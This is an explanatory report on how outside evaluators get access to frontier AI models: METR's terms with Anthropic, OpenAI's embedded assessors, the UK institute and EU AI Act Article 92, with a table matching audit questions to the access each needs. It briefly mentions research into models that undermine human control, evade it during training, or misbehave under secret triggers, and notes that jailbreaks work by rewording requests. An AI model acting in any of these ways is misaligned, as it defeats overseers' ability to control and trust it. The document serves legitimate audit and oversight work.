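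In October 2026, Anthropic gave a METR team access close to that of its own employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes a team of six with company equipment, office space and internal tools. Under the publication terms quoted in a Ukrainian news report by Dmytro Syzov (2026), Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in a few categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of how the models are built. METR may tell readers about the removals and say whether it thinks they were justified.

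METR describes a broader rule for its assessment published in November, under which Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't already public. The assessment began in August, before the October announcement, which may explain the difference. METR could still say that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether METR's findings depended on that evidence.

OpenAI named four assessors in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their access varies with the task:

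- **Apollo Research** has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They are studying whether models try to undermine human control and whether OpenAI would notice.
- **METR** is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour. It can query versions of the model saved during training and read the monitoring records.
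- **Transluce** has six weeks on site to review OpenAI's internal tests of model behaviour, as described in its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- **Goodfire** is studying the models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but can't do so just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

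OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz agrees and thinks Goodfire's part looks like contract work for OpenAI, though he welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors. The confirmation rule seems the most serious restriction, because staff may be the only source for problems that nobody wrote down.

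Government institutes test models by agreement with developers. The UK AI Security Institute has had access to unreleased safeguards and to models without some of their protections. The detail it publishes varies. It named Mythos 5 when it reported on the July 2026 incident, but did not name the two systems whose safeguards it compared in 2025.

Since August 2026, Article 92 of the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models when a company's documents aren't enough to establish whether it complies, or when the Commission is investigating a Europe-wide risk. The Commission can require access through an interface or other technical means, including access to source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It can fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It must protect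 trade secrets, which limits what it can publish. Casper and colleagues note that Google lobbied in 2021 against relying on source code, arguing that testing inputs and outputs would always be a better way to verify performance.

This power makes the Commission less dependent on a developer's goodwill than the other evaluators are, but it isn't a system for approving models before release. A right to inspect a model is also of little use without people who know how to test one. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, likewise said of Anthropic's arrangement with METR that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

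### Matching the access to the question

Because deeper access is costly, an auditor should ask for the least that can answer the question.

| Audit question | Least access needed | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Can users get harmful help by rewording a request? | Replies from the product with its filters on | Whether attacks that the auditor didn't try would work |
| Did the model refuse or fail to understand? | Replies to harmful and harmless requests in the same disguise | Whether the system blocked the format itself |
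| Does the public get the system that the auditor tested? | An ordinary customer account | Small differences, unless the auditor sends many prompts |
| Does the protection come from the model or its filters? | Replies from a second version without filters | Whether one new attack could defeat both |
| How likely is a particular harmful reply that almost never occurs? | Token probabilities | The chance of the same help in other words |
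| Could someone remove the safeguards from a model with published weights? | The ability to fine-tune the model | Whether a more skilled attacker would need less effort |
| What inside the model causes a failure? | Weights and activations | Whether there are other causes that the method misses |
| Did the developer test the model properly and act on the results? | Documents and interviews with staff | Whether the records are complete |
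| Did training encourage the model to evade human control? | Training records and versions saved during training | Whether the behaviour would appear in ordinary use |
| Does the model misbehave under a secret condition? | No level of access reliably settles this, though weights and training data improve the chances | Whether the condition exists at all |
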